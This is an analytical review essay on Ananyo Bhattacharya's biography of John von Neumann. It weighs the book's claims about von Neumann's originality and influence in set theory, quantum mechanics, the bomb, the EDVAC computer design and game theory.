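# The Man from the Future, Ananyo Bhattacharya's biography of John von Neumann

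## What the book is and what it claims

*The Man from the Future* is science writer Ananyo Bhattacharya's biography of the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann (1903–1957). Allen Lane published it in Britain in October 2021 and W. W. Norton in the United States in February 2022. Von Neumann worked on the foundations of mathematics, quantum physics, the atomic bomb, the computer, game theory (the mathematics of conflict and cooperation) and machines that copy themselves. Bhattacharya argues that this work shaped the present far more than most people realise.

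Von Neumann grew up in a wealthy Jewish family in Budapest. His father, a lawyer turned investment banker, held that mathematics makes no money. In *The forgotten Einstein*, an article for *The Spectator*, Bhattacharya recounts that they agreed on a compromise in which the son would study chemistry in Berlin while working towards a mathematics doctorate in Budapest. In 1926 he settled in Göttingen, Germany, where David Hilbert led the university's mathematicians and the young Werner Heisenberg was working out quantum mechanics. He moved to Princeton in 1930, and in 1933 took a permanent post at the new Institute for Advanced Study, where Albert Einstein was a colleague. From 1943 he worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos in New Mexico. After the war he advised the American army, navy and air force, IBM, and the RAND Corporation, a military research organisation in California. According to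 the American Institute of Physics, he chaired the Defense Department's advisory committee on guided missiles from 1954 and sat on the Atomic Energy Commission from 1955. He still held both posts when he died of cancer on 8 February 1957, aged 53.

Penguin's author page for Bhattacharya lists a physics degree from Oxford, a doctorate from Imperial College London in protein crystallography (the study of protein molecules using their crystals), medical research in San Diego, and then journalism at *The Economist* and *Nature*. He gave up his job to write the book, which took about two and a half years. "It was never intended to be a biography," he told the Indian magazine Frontline; he calls it "more of a biography of his ideas". He gave two reasons for writing it. The first was that von Neumann's name kept turning up in game theory, artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and quantum computing,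 and no book explained why. The second was that a schoolteacher had been unable to tell him what mathematics was for, beyond checking a shopping bill.

The subtitle varies by edition. Allen Lane's edition, Norton's hardcover and the British paperback have *The Visionary Life of John von Neumann*. Norton's paperback, which the bookseller Sons and Daughters Books dates to 21 February 2023, has *The Visionary Ideas of John von Neumann*. The 2024 Italian translation has *Le idee visionarie*, as Bartocci (2024) gives it in *John von Neumann, il visionario*. Morneau-Guerin (2022), in *The Man from the Future*, a review for the Mathematical Association of America, prints *Ideas* beside the hardcover's ISBN, but Kirkus Reviews and library catalogues list the same ISBN with *Life*. *Ideas* better describes the book Bhattacharya says he set out to write.

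### The fingerprints and the time traveller

Bhattacharya states his thesis in the introduction. In a passage that The New Republic quotes, he writes that von Neumann's views inform how we think about ourselves as a species, our social and economic dealings, and machines that could raise us up or destroy us. "Look around you and you will see Johnny's fingerprints everywhere," he writes. He went further in *The Spectator*, writing that "more than anyone else, John von Neumann created the future."

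The title comes from the same introduction. Bhattacharya writes that von Neumann's thinking bears so closely on today's problems that one might take him for a time traveller, "quietly seeding ideas that he knew would be needed" (quoted in *Brilliant polymath, troubled person*, Robinson's 2021 review for *Physics World*). The idea resembles a joke von Neumann's colleagues used to make, that he belonged to a superior species and had studied human beings until he could imitate them perfectly.

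This works well as an introduction to the book, but as an argument it conflates foresight with influence. Bhattacharya told Frontline that in letters of the late 1930s von Neumann predicted the course of the Second World War and the persecution of Europe's Jews. He was right about both, but he also expected a third world war within ten years of the second, and was wrong. Neither forecast affected what happened. An idea can look prophetic today because von Neumann saw what was coming anyway, or because people read him and built what he had described, and only the second explanation supports the thesis.

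In a text adapted from the book for Literary Hub, Bhattacharya complains that von Neumann's achievements are now "all but forgotten", overshadowed by the caricature of him as Dr Strangelove, the ex-Nazi scientist in Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film about nuclear war. Von Neumann was one of several models for the character. Kubrick could draw on his support for preventive war against the Soviet Union, that is, attacking it before it grew more dangerous, though von Neumann later changed his mind. In the introduction, which also opens the 2023 French translation, *L'homme qui venait du futur*, Bhattacharya gives two more reasons for the neglect. Von Neumann's contributions are so varied that hardly anyone can sum them up, and people remember his feats of mental arithmetic instead.

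Calling von Neumann "forgotten" is a bit strong. Mathematicians still study von Neumann algebras, engineers still speak of the von Neumann architecture, and Bhattacharya says that von Neumann was as famous as a mathematician can be when he died. The complaint does seem fair when applied to the general public. But this neglect does not support the thesis that he made the modern world, because a man can be less famous than he deserves without having done that.

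### Three ways to leave a fingerprint

The claim that von Neumann shaped the modern world could mean that he had an idea first, that he gave it the form in which it spread, or that without him it would have come much later or not at all. Each needs a different kind of evidence, and showing that he worked on an idea doesn't prove that he originated it.

Bhattacharya's accounts differ in how much they credit von Neumann with being first. In *The Spectator*, Bhattacharya says that von Neumann "proposed the idea" that burning coal and oil was warming the Earth. In the text adapted from the book, von Neumann is "alert to the idea", which implies that it was already in circulation. In the introduction, the young von Neumann helps to lay the *mathematical* foundations of quantum mechanics, whereas in the Literary Hub version he lays its foundations. The New Republic's reviewer finds the fingerprints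 line mildly overdone because von Neumann "wasn't always an original thinker" and did his greatest work as one of a group of talented people. The review also cites an earlier biographer, Norman Macrae, who remarked that von Neumann never had the strokes of irrational intuition that lead to startling new ideas, and envied Einstein for having them.

A claim about form can survive that objection, because it requires only that von Neumann produced the version everybody else picked up, even if the idea came from other people. The evidence for it is what those who followed him read and copied. Bhattacharya's favourite case is the computer. When Frontline asked him which contribution had the greatest effect, he chose computing. He pointed to the EDVAC report, the 1945 design for a machine that keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data, and to the progress reports on the Princeton computer,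 which went out to nearly 200 groups around the world. A mailing list of that size is decent evidence that the ideas spread, but not of who thought of them. André Ourednik, the novelist and researcher who wrote the preface to the French edition, similarly sees von Neumann's gift as taking ideas that others had formulated, stripping away what was superfluous, and joining them into a new structure.

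The claim that von Neumann was necessary is the boldest and the hardest to check, because it concerns a history that did not happen. The best available test is to look for rivals and estimate how far behind they were, since he may have saved the world decades if nobody was close, but only a year or two if others were nearly there. Bhattacharya makes a claim of this kind about the plutonium bomb, telling Frontline that it is uncertain whether the project would have gone ahead without von Neumann's intervention. Ourednik considers the whole career and asks whether any of this would exist if von Neumann had never lived. He distrusts the quick "no", which he traces to the myth of the self-made man and to a habit of writing about scientists as though they were saints. He is just as wary of histories in which technology advances regardless and individuals hardly matter. He concludes that von Neumann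 accelerated tendencies that were already under way. That is probably the right sort of answer, but it is vague without an estimate of how much he accelerated them.

One of the three claims can easily be true without the others. Someone may have an idea first without anyone taking it up, or may publish the standard account of something that several groups had nearly finished. The physicist Freeman Dyson, a former colleague whom Bhattacharya quotes in the introduction, thought that von Neumann became steadily less deep and more important as he moved from pure mathematics to physics and then to economics and engineering. If Dyson was right, the case for originality should be strongest in the early chapters and the case for influence in the later ones.

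In *The Man from the Future*, Bhattacharya writes that von Neumann came across the ENIAC, the pioneering electronic computer at the University of Pennsylvania, while scouring the country for machines that could simulate bombs. Penguin's page for the book overstates his role by crediting him with creating the first programmable digital computer.

### The plan of the book

The book has a short introduction, eight chapters that mostly cover one field each, and a short epilogue. The English titles below come from the Arlington Heights Memorial Library's catalogue entry. The page counts are based on the contents page of the French edition and run from the start of each part to the start of the next.

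| Part | Subject | Pages in French |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction: Who Was John von Neumann? | The thesis | 4 |
| 1. Made in Budapest | Childhood and schooling | 12 |
| 2. To Infinity and Beyond | Set theory and the crisis in the foundations of mathematics | 22 |
| 3. The Quantum Evangelist | Quantum mechanics | 48 |
| 4. Project Y and the Super | The atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb | 46 |
| 5. The Convoluted Birth of the Modern Computer | Computing, from the ENIAC to Apple | 52 |
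| 6. A Theory of Games | Game theory and economics | 54 |
| 7. The Think Tank by the Sea | RAND and nuclear strategy | 56 |
| 8. The Rise of the Replicators | Self-replicating machines and artificial minds | 68 |
| Epilogue: The Man from Which Future? | Von Neumann's character and his thoughts on surviving technology | 6 |

These page counts come from the French edition. The English text is shorter (the first American edition has 353 numbered pages, including notes and index), but the proportions should be roughly the same. Von Neumann's youth gets 12 pages, while game theory and RAND together get 110, nearly a third of the eight chapters' total length. The longest chapter, at 68 pages, covers self-replicating machines, the subject on which von Neumann left the most for others to do. His unfinished manuscript on it was published only in 1966, nine years after his death.

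The book treats von Neumann's fields separately, roughly in the order of his life, though his work in them overlapped. In the year he joined the bomb project, he also finished a 640-page treatise on game theory with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, and Bhattacharya covers the two projects two chapters apart. This arrangement lets a reader follow one idea from beginning to end, but it means some jumping back and forth in time. The New Republic's reviewer thought Bhattacharya handled the connections between fields well, especially between the bomb and the computer, and called him "less biographer than cartographer".

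### Method and sources

After the opening chapter, Bhattacharya treats each topic in the same way. He describes a problem as it stood before von Neumann, explains what von Neumann did about it, and traces what others later did with the result. His account of game theory, for instance, leads to the auctions through which Google and Amazon sell advertising. This structure helps readers judge how much von Neumann added to his predecessors' work, but it also leaves him absent for long stretches, which some reviewers disliked.

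The choice of problems weakens the book's thesis that von Neumann's influence is "everywhere". According to The Arts Desk's review, *Ananyo Bhattacharya*, Bhattacharya is selective about the mathematics and concentrates on work with wider implications. None of the eight chapters is about von Neumann algebras, for example, although Morneau-Guerin describes them as von Neumann's most voluminous contribution to pure mathematics, with more than 500 pages of his own writing. Bhattacharya mentions in the introduction that Vaughan Jones won a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, for exploring a tiny part of the subject half a century later. Leaving out a fuller treatment is surely the right decision for a general reader, but some of the influence the book finds comes from selecting work that had visible results.

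Bhattacharya told Frontline that he could not visit von Neumann's archives in the United States and that the book does not rely heavily on archives. He drew on von Neumann's letters, a brother's account of their upbringing, interviews available online, Macrae's biography, and technical histories such as William Aspray's *John von Neumann and the Origins of Modern Computing*. He doubts that more time in the archives would have told him much about von Neumann's personality. He may be right, but a historian would also look to the drafts and correspondence there to settle who had an idea first, and on that question Bhattacharya mostly has to trust the scholars who have examined them.

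Bhattacharya's account of von Neumann's character draws on two members of his family. The economist Marina von Neumann Whitman, his daughter by his first marriage, encouraged the project and answered Bhattacharya's questions. She told him that her father tended to be oblivious to the emotional needs of people around him, and when he asked whether the real von Neumann was the genial host or the cynic, she said both were. Klára Dán, von Neumann's second wife, wrote some of the earliest computer programs and left an unfinished memoir, "A Grasshopper in Very Tall Grass", which the Computer History Museum's *There at the Creation* places among the von Neumann papers. Bhattacharya calls it a journal, which could suggest that she kept it during the marriage, but according to Scientific American's podcast *Lost Women of Science* she began it around 1962, about five years after her husband's death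 and not long before her own. Its chapter on him, "Johnny", opens by describing a man both "childish and good-humoured, sophisticated and savage", whom she had given up trying to explain.

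## Set theory, quantum mechanics, the bomb and the computer

The longest argument in *The Man from the Future* runs from a puzzle about sets, through quantum mechanics and the atomic bomb, to the computer. In Morneau-Guerin's summary, Bhattacharya contends that von Neumann's early work in logic and set theory prepared him for the modern computer. Bhattacharya makes the same case in *How the information age really began*, an essay for the magazine Engelsberg Ideas. Some steps in the argument are much stronger than others.

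### Sets, Hilbert and Gödel

By the early twentieth century mathematicians were using sets, or collections of things, as the common language of their subject. Bertrand Russell had found that careless use of sets led to contradictions. One example is the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. If it contains itself, then it doesn't, and if it doesn't, then it does. In the thesis he published in 1925, von Neumann proposed axioms that avoid such contradictions. He allowed enormous collections like Russell's, but ruled that they could not be members of any collection, including themselves.

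As a student he also found a neat way to define each whole number as the set of all the smaller ones. Zero is the empty set, one is the set containing zero, two is the set containing zero and one, and the pattern continues past the finite numbers. Bhattacharya explains this with Lego, an explanation Morneau-Guerin admired. Ernst Zermelo had written axioms for sets before von Neumann, in 1908, but textbooks still use von Neumann's definition of numbers. Within mathematics, he has a fair claim to both an original idea and the form in which it spread.

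In 1928 David Hilbert asked his followers to show that mathematics is complete (its axioms suffice to prove every true statement), consistent (they never lead to a contradiction) and decidable (a step-by-step procedure can tell whether any given statement has a proof). Two years later, at a meeting in Königsberg, the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel announced that the first task was impossible. If a consistent system of axioms is rich enough for arithmetic, and a procedure can list those axioms, then the system can neither prove nor refute some statements.

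Von Neumann was in the audience and soon worked out that such a system cannot prove its own consistency either. Gödel already had that result. Morneau-Guerin notes that von Neumann quietly gave up any claim to share the credit. The New Republic quotes his later remark on "how humiliatingly easily my own views regarding the absolute mathematical truth changed".

Gödel gave each logical symbol a number, then combined these numbers so that every formula had its own. One way to do this is to raise successive prime numbers to the powers given by the symbols' numbers and multiply the results. Because every whole number breaks down into primes in only one way, anyone can recover the formula from its number. Statements about formulas then become statements about numbers, so a system of arithmetic can be used to describe its own proofs. Bhattacharya sees the beginnings of software in this method.

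### One theory in place of two

When von Neumann reached Göttingen in 1926, physicists had two theories of the atom that gave the same answers but looked nothing alike. Werner Heisenberg calculated with matrices, rectangular arrays of numbers, while Erwin Schrödinger used an equation for waves. Von Neumann treated both as descriptions of the same abstract space, which he named Hilbert space. It resembles ordinary space but has infinitely many dimensions. The state of a physical system is an arrow in this space, and each measurable quantity is an operator, a rule that turns one arrow into another. The matrix and wave theories describe the same arrows and operators in different coordinates.

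The Guardian Weekly's review of the book, *Number cruncher*, credits von Neumann with showing that the two theories "were one and the same". That is too generous if it means he was the first to show this. Schrödinger had argued for the equivalence in 1926, and Paul Dirac and Pascual Jordan had each worked out a common formalism, though mathematicians objected to some of the devices in it. Von Neumann contributed rigour, and his *Mathematical Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* (1932) gave the theory the form that mathematicians adopted. The teenage Alan Turing was one of the book's early readers, having chosen it as a school prize.

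Bhattacharya calls the framework rigorous but says little about how von Neumann made it so. According to an unsigned German review on the web pages of a mathematician named Werner at the Free University of Berlin, the book regrettably has nothing on von Neumann's modern definition of a self-adjoint operator. An operator must be self-adjoint to represent a measurable quantity. This condition guarantees that measurements give real numbers, and that any state is a combination of states in which the quantity has a definite (or nearly definite) value. The condition is subtle for quantities with no upper limit, such as momentum, and von Neumann found the right way to state it.

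The same reviewer complains that the book gives barely half a page to operator algebras, families of operators that mathematicians now name after von Neumann. The reviewer concedes that readers uninterested in mathematical detail will miss nothing, and refers others to an essay by the mathematician Paul Halmos. But quantum mechanics supports the thesis mainly because von Neumann supplied its standard mathematical form, and self-adjoint operators are a large part of that form.

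### Grete Hermann's objection

For most measurements quantum mechanics predicts only probabilities. Some physicists hoped that particles also carried hidden variables, unobserved quantities that would fix each outcome in advance. In his 1932 book von Neumann offered a proof that this was impossible. He assumed that in any collection of similar systems, the average of the sum of any two quantities equals the sum of their averages. From this and some milder assumptions he derived the standard quantum formula for averages. He then showed that under that formula no collection of systems has a definite value for every quantity at once. Particles whose hidden variables had the same values would form such a collection, so hidden variables seemed to be ruled out.

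Grete Hermann, a German mathematician and philosopher who had earned her doctorate under Emmy Noether at Göttingen, published an objection in 1935. According to the Nederlands Tijdschrift voor Natuurkunde article *Grete Hermann*, she accepted that averages add up in the collections that quantum mechanics describes, but argued that nothing guarantees they also add up in the smaller groups that hidden variables would pick out. Assuming that they do means assuming most of the conclusion, and she put her objection under a heading about the "circle" in the proof.

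An example shows how much the assumption rules out. In suitable units, measuring an electron's spin along one axis gives either 1 or −1, and so does measuring it along a second axis at right angles to the first. In quantum mechanics the sum of the two spins can also be measured, and the result is √2 or −√2. If a hidden variable fixed all three values beforehand, the third could never be the sum of the other two, because two numbers that are each 1 or −1 add up to 2, 0 or −2. The values can still add up on average over many electrons, even if they don't for any single one.

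John Bell made the same objection in 1966 and became much better known for it. In *Homer nodded*, Mermin and Schack (2018) call the gap notorious. Some historians now defend von Neumann, arguing that he claimed only that a hidden-variable theory would need a very different structure from quantum mechanics. Mermin and Schack disagree with those who say that Hermann and Bell misunderstood him.

Michael Orthofer, reviewing the book for the Complete Review, welcomed the space it gives to Hermann, and Morneau-Guerin called Bhattacharya's treatment of the dispute "evenhanded". Hermann deserves the attention for more than this one correction. The philosopher Elise Crull, quoted in Physics World, ranks her work among the "first, and finest" philosophical treatments of quantum mechanics. Reichenberger (2024), in *Grete Hermann's ethical philosophy of physics*, warns against the simple story that her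 refutation lay forgotten for thirty years. Hermann had sent several leading physicists an earlier manuscript that already criticised the proof. If physicists still treated the question as closed, the proof's influence owed more to von Neumann's reputation than to the soundness of his argument.

The chapter also follows a dispute over measurement that von Neumann's formulation sharpened. In his account, a quantum state changes smoothly until someone measures it, then jumps to a definite result. Bhattacharya quotes a 1973 letter in which the American physicist Hugh Everett dismissed this jump as a "magic" process. Everett's alternative, now known as the many-worlds interpretation, has no such jump. Physicists have never settled the dispute, and Bhattacharya repeats their joke that new interpretations keep appearing and "none ever go away".

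### What the bomb needed

In 1943 Robert Oppenheimer asked von Neumann to join what he called a "somewhat Buck Rogers project" at Los Alamos. There von Neumann helped design the arrangement of wedge-shaped explosives that compressed the plutonium core of the Nagasaki bomb. Bhattacharya calls his contributions to the device "decisive". They may have been, but the physicist Seth Neddermeyer was working on implosion before von Neumann arrived, and a large laboratory turned the idea into a weapon. Of all von Neumann's work, this is a good candidate for having been necessary, but the book can't settle whether it was.

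Von Neumann's work on the bomb matters to the argument about computers mainly because of the arithmetic it required. The equations for shock waves rarely have neat solutions, so someone has to solve them numerically, one small step at a time. The New Republic reports that scientists visiting a computing installation would find it already busy with one of von Neumann's shock-wave problems. Metropolis (1987), recalling his own years at Los Alamos, notes that von Neumann advised both that laboratory and the army's Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, which was paying for the ENIAC. Von Neumann was therefore well placed to bring the two together.

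Los Alamos needed an enormous amount of computing, but until 1952 it had nothing of its own more advanced than IBM punched-card machines. Haigh, Priestley and Rope, in *Los Alamos Bets on ENIAC* (2014), recount how the laboratory's staff took over the ENIAC for several weeks from the end of 1945, before the army had declared it fully operational. The computer's first real problem was a simplified model of a hydrogen bomb igniting.

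### The EDVAC report

Von Neumann learned of the ENIAC by chance. One evening in the summer of 1944, Herman Goldstine, a mathematician serving in the army at Aberdeen, recognised him on a railway platform and introduced himself. They chatted amiably until Goldstine mentioned that he was working with a team in Philadelphia on an electronic machine that could do more than 300 multiplications a second. Goldstine remembered the rest of the conversation as more like an oral examination for a doctorate.

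John Mauchly and J. Presper Eckert had designed the ENIAC to calculate artillery tables. It had about 18,000 vacuum tubes and filled a room roughly 30 feet by 56. When von Neumann saw it that August, it was still more than a year from completion, and one of the first ways he helped was by persuading the army to keep paying for it. The machine was fast, but operators had to reset its switches and cables for every new kind of problem. Von Neumann and the team were soon planning a successor, the EDVAC.

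By April 1945 he had written the "First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC", part of it on a train to Los Alamos. The ENIAC was still secret, and he wanted to keep clear of engineering detail, so he described the circuits as networks of idealised nerve cells. He took these from a 1943 paper by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts. He divided the machine into five "organs":

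- an arithmetic unit, which adds, multiplies and so on;
- a control unit, which makes sure that instructions run in the right order;
- a memory, which holds both the instructions and the numbers they work on;
- an input unit;
- an output unit.

The EDVAC's design was much plainer than the ENIAC's, with one unit that could add instead of 20. Bhattacharya quotes Haigh and his colleagues, who compare von Neumann to "a Calvinist zealot" taking over a gaudy cathedral and whitewashing the frescoes. Fewer parts meant fewer breakdowns, but the design was slower because instructions and data have to come out of the memory one after another. Engineers still call this delay the von Neumann bottleneck.

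### Did logic lead to the computer?

Bhattacharya claims that in this report von Neumann turned the "abstract musings" of Gödel and Turing into a practical blueprint. Bhattacharya sees Gödel's numbering as a forerunner of code, since it lets the same numbers serve as data and as statements. In 1936 Turing had taken up the last of Hilbert's tasks and shown that mathematics is not decidable. For his proof he imagined simple machines that read and write symbols on an endless tape. One of these, the universal machine, can imitate any other machine whose coded description is on its tape, much like a computer running a program. Turing was in Princeton soon afterwards, with an office near von Neumann's, and Goldstine was sure that von Neumann had understood the significance of Turing's work.

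The Berlin reviewer praises Bhattacharya for drawing these connections, which historians have argued over for decades. HuffPost's *What Apple and Microsoft Owe to Turing* (2013) credits Turing with inventing the stored program. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi had called this claim "simply ahistorical" in an editorial earlier that year (*Who Begat Computing?*, in *Communications of the ACM*). Vardi traced the uniform treatment of programs and data to Gödel in 1931 and thought such ideas had undoubtedly influenced von Neumann, a view close to Bhattacharya's.

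The best evidence of Turing's influence on von Neumann comes from three lectures that Mark Priestley found among Goldstine's papers. In a 2020 column for *Communications of the ACM*, Thomas Haigh and Priestley date them to the summer or autumn of 1945. Von Neumann explained the universal machine in them and called the idea "simple and neat". The lectures settle the old question of whether he knew Turing's paper well at about the time he was designing the EDVAC. He did, but he used it only to introduce the theory of computation. He also pointed out its limits as a guide to real machines, whose users can't wait forever for an answer.

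Haigh and Priestley find no trace of Turing's machine in the EDVAC report or in von Neumann's other detailed writings on computer design from 1945 and 1946. He also didn't mention it when lobbying for money to build computers. They cannot name any important feature of the design that he could have taken only from Turing, and they point out that groups at Harvard, Bell Labs and Philadelphia had begun building computers without knowing of Turing's work. E. G. Daylight, a historian of computing, replied that not every kind of knowledge gets written down. That's true, but von Neumann readily acknowledged Turing in his later theory of automata, so his silence here is some evidence that he didn't draw on Turing for the design.

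The link to Gödel has a different weakness. Bhattacharya illustrates it with von Neumann's remark that "words" coding the orders "are handled in the memory just like numbers". Von Neumann wrote this about the machine he was planning at Princeton. He had been more cautious in the EDVAC report, as Haigh, Priestley and Rope show in *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* (2014). One digit in each word of memory would mark it as an instruction or a number, and a program could change only the memory address in an instruction. Both von Neumann and Eckert had practical reasons for using a single memory. Von Neumann expected programs to be short compared with the data, and one mechanism was simpler than two. Eckert's reasons were that problems differ in how much room they need for instructions and for data, and that with a shared memory the designer need not guess the balance.

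Bhattacharya's milder claim, that logic had prepared von Neumann's mind, is better supported. Haigh and Priestley agree that his background in logic deeply shaped his approach, and they think it helped him produce a simpler and cleaner plan than anyone before him. Training in reducing mathematics to a few axioms would have been useful to someone redesigning the ENIAC, even if he applied no theorem to the design.

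### Whose design was it?

Goldstine was delighted with the report. He had it typed with only von Neumann's name on the title page and sent dozens of copies to people who were starting to build computers. Eckert and Mauchly, who hoped to patent parts of the design, were furious. They accused von Neumann of rehashing their work and exaggerating his part in it. According to The New Republic, some colleagues also resented the money he made from the ideas through consulting contracts.

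The surviving evidence does not settle who thought of what. Eckert had invented the mercury delay line, which made a large, fairly cheap electronic memory possible, and some historians argue that he and Mauchly thought of storing programs by January 1944, before they met von Neumann. Arthur Burks, another member of the ENIAC team, believed von Neumann's contribution was crucial because he looked past the engineering and produced the first coherent plan. Haigh and colleagues conclude that not every feature of the report was new, and that its influence came from the way von Neumann put them together.

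There is excellent evidence that the design spread. Turing cited the EDVAC report within nine months, when he was planning his own computer. According to Bhattacharya's essay, progress reports on the Princeton machine went to about 175 institutions. IBM's first commercial computer, the 701, was practically a copy of that machine. Others, including Eckert and Mauchly, also helped spread the ideas. Haigh and Priestley note that early builders relied more directly on lectures and reports from 1946 than on the EDVAC report itself, and Eckert and Mauchly gave some of those lectures.

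Von Neumann said he wanted to keep as much of computing as he could in the public domain. On 19 October 1973, after a long patent dispute, an American judge ruled that the electronic digital computer belonged there. Bhattacharya links von Neumann's openness to the open-source software movement. However, that openness was only part of the reason for the ruling. The judge treated von Neumann's EDVAC report as a publication that counted against the ENIAC patent, and also found that Eckert and Mauchly had taken basic ideas from another inventor, John Atanasoff.

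None of this fits the claim on Penguin's page that von Neumann "created" the first programmable digital computer. Haigh and Priestley call the ENIAC the first programmable electronic computer, and Bhattacharya himself calls it the "brainchild" of Mauchly and Eckert. Robinson writes in his *Physics World* review that von Neumann helped to design the first such machine after the war, a more modest claim that puts the date too late. Paul Duguid wrote in the *Times Literary Supplement* that anyone who bases von Neumann's fame on the computer or the bomb "must recognize that he did not work alone".

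The computer is therefore strong evidence that von Neumann gave an idea the form in which it spread, but weak evidence that he had the idea first. Whether he was necessary depends on how close his rivals were. Groups at Harvard, Bell Labs and IBM were well behind him, still planning machines that used relays and paper tape. The Philadelphia team was much closer, and would probably have built something like the EDVAC within a few years even without him. Their version might have spread more slowly, because they wanted to patent it.

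### Klára Dán's program

The first program in the new style ran on the ENIAC. Around April 1947 von Neumann realised that the machine could be set up to imitate a computer of the EDVAC type. Haigh, Priestley and Rope, in *Engineering "The Miracle of the ENIAC"* (2014), trace how other people made this work. Adele Goldstine, a mathematician married to Herman, wrote a detailed plan by July. Jean Bartik, one of the original ENIAC programmers, developed it with a team of contractors and Richard Clippinger of the army's laboratory at Aberdeen. In early 1948 the physicist Nick Metropolis and von Neumann's wife Klára Dán devised a larger set of instructions, and Metropolis had it running by April.

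Dán had started work for Los Alamos around June 1947, aged 35, with no training in mathematics beyond school. In her memoir she called herself a "mathematical moron", though she found programming "just like a very amusing and rather intricate jigsaw puzzle". She worked on a Monte Carlo simulation, which uses random numbers to follow a sample of possible events, in this case the collisions of neutrons in a chain reaction. Her husband wrote the first plan, a sequence of 81 steps, and drew an early flow diagram. She then seems to have taken the main responsibility for the diagrams and the code.

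Each punched card recorded the state of one neutron at one moment. The ENIAC read the card, used random numbers to determine whether the neutron escaped, bounced off an atom, was absorbed by one or split one, and punched new cards with the result. Operators sorted these and fed them back in. The production run began on 17 April 1948, was interrupted by hardware faults, and finished on 10 May after more than 20,000 cards. Six weeks later, on 21 June, the Manchester Baby, a small British machine that many histories call the first stored-program computer, ran a program of 17 instructions.

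Bhattacharya describes Dán's 800-command program as the first useful and complex modern program to run on any computer. Haigh and colleagues largely agree, but they correct one point. The listing they found, 28 pages in Dán's handwriting with about 840 instructions, belongs to a second series of calculations that autumn. They have not found the code from the spring, but they judge from the diagrams and other records that it was about as complex.

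Whether this made the ENIAC a stored-program computer depends on the definition. People set its instructions and fixed data by hand on banks of switches, which the machine could read but not change. The Computer History Museum's *Programming the ENIAC* accepts that the episode complicates the Baby's claim to be first. Bhattacharya's description, "a sort of EDVAC-style computer", is about right.

He ends his essay by complaining that von Neumann and Dán are no longer well known. The complaint is far more convincing about Dán, since Peter Galison's classic study of the early simulations mentions her only in a list of early women programmers.

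## Game theory, self-replicating machines and surviving technology

The book turns from machines to people with game theory. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern aimed to treat economic behaviour as games of strategy. They first had to assign numbers to what people want.

### Measuring what people want

Many economists of the time were content to rank a person's preferences without measuring their strength. Von Neumann realised that choices between gambles could provide such a measure, called utility. Suppose someone likes A best, B next and C least, and that A has a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0. The person is offered a choice between B for certain and a gamble that gives either A or C, and the chance of A is raised until they have no preference. If that happens at a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, the utility of B is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0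 = 0.7.

The method works only for someone whose choices are consistent. In the modern version of the theory, such a person can compare any two options, and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Some gamble between A and C is then exactly as good to them as B. Mixing the same third possibility into two gambles never reverses their preference between them. Anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if they were maximising average utility.

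Bhattacharya compares the resulting utility scale to a thermometer in a bowl of soup. The analogy holds in that both scales have an arbitrary zero and unit, so an option with a utility of 0.8 isn't twice as good as one at 0.4, just as soup at 40 °C isn't twice as hot as soup at 20 °C. Two bowls of soup can be compared with a thermometer, but the theory gives no way to compare two people's utilities.

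David Nirenberg, the historian who directs the Institute for Advanced Study, objects to the whole passage in The Nation's *The World John von Neumann Built*. Bhattacharya writes of a "happiness" scale and credits von Neumann with "a rigorous way to assign numbers to nebulous human desires and predilections". Nirenberg replies that we have no reason to think people can rank their desires, let alone measure them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern defended one of their axioms merely by calling it "plausible and generally accepted". They also named their model individual after Robinson Crusoe, and Nirenberg points out that Defoe's hero has inconsistent preferences. Crusoe is about to thank God for his solitary life when he realises he would rather pray to be rescued from it.

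The usual reply is that the theorem represents consistent choices and does not measure happiness. David Friedman (2009) gives an example in *ambiguity of utility*. Many people would choose to know for months that they are about to die over dying without warning, because they have things to finish and people to talk to. Their choice means that the warning has a higher utility for them, even though it would make them miserable.

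This answers only half of Nirenberg's objection. The theorem doesn't require happiness to behave like temperature, but it assumes that people can rank their options, and someone as changeable as Crusoe has no utility scale. Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that one may doubt whether a person can always decide between two alternatives. Bhattacharya could easily have avoided the objection about temperature by not using the word "happiness".

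Experiments provide a stronger case against the axioms than Defoe does. In the usual version of a puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, people choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and many of the same people now choose the chance of $5 million. No set of utilities fits both answers, because the second pair is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each option. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky later built a rival theory of choice on findings like this. Such findings damage utility theory as a description of how people choose, though it may still be good advice. Nirenberg complains that Bhattacharya describes the theory and then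 celebrates it without criticizing it, and any such criticism would have to weigh this evidence.

### Cutting the cake

Von Neumann had proved his central theorem about games in 1928. Bhattacharya explains it with the old trick for sharing a cake, in which one child cuts and the other chooses. The cutter expects to get the smaller piece, and so makes it as large as possible by cutting the cake in half. Neither child can do better than half against a sensible opponent.

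The child who chooses can see where the cut is, but in many games the players move at the same time, and a predictable player loses. Suppose Anna and Ben each show one side of a coin. Ben pays Anna £3 if both show heads and £1 if both show tails, and she pays him £2 if the coins differ. The game is fair if both toss their coins, but Ben can do better by showing heads at random three times in eight. When Anna shows heads, her average result is then 3 × 3/8 − 2 × 5/8, a loss of an eighth of a pound. When she shows tails, it is 1 × 5/8 − 2 × 3/8, the same loss. Anna can limit her average loss to that amount by also showing heads at random three times in eight.

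The minimax theorem guarantees that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, an average payoff that one player can secure and the other can stop them from exceeding, provided that both may choose their moves at random.

The French mathematician Émile Borel had studied random strategies in the early 1920s, but doubted that the minimax theorem held in general. Von Neumann's friend and fellow mathematician Ulam (1958) recounts in the memoir *John von Neumann 1903-1957* that a paper by Borel led von Neumann to the subject. Von Neumann insisted in 1953 that he had developed his ideas before reading Borel, and that he had nothing worth publishing until he had the theorem. Whichever account is right, the proof is one of von Neumann's better claims to originality, because Borel had doubted the result.

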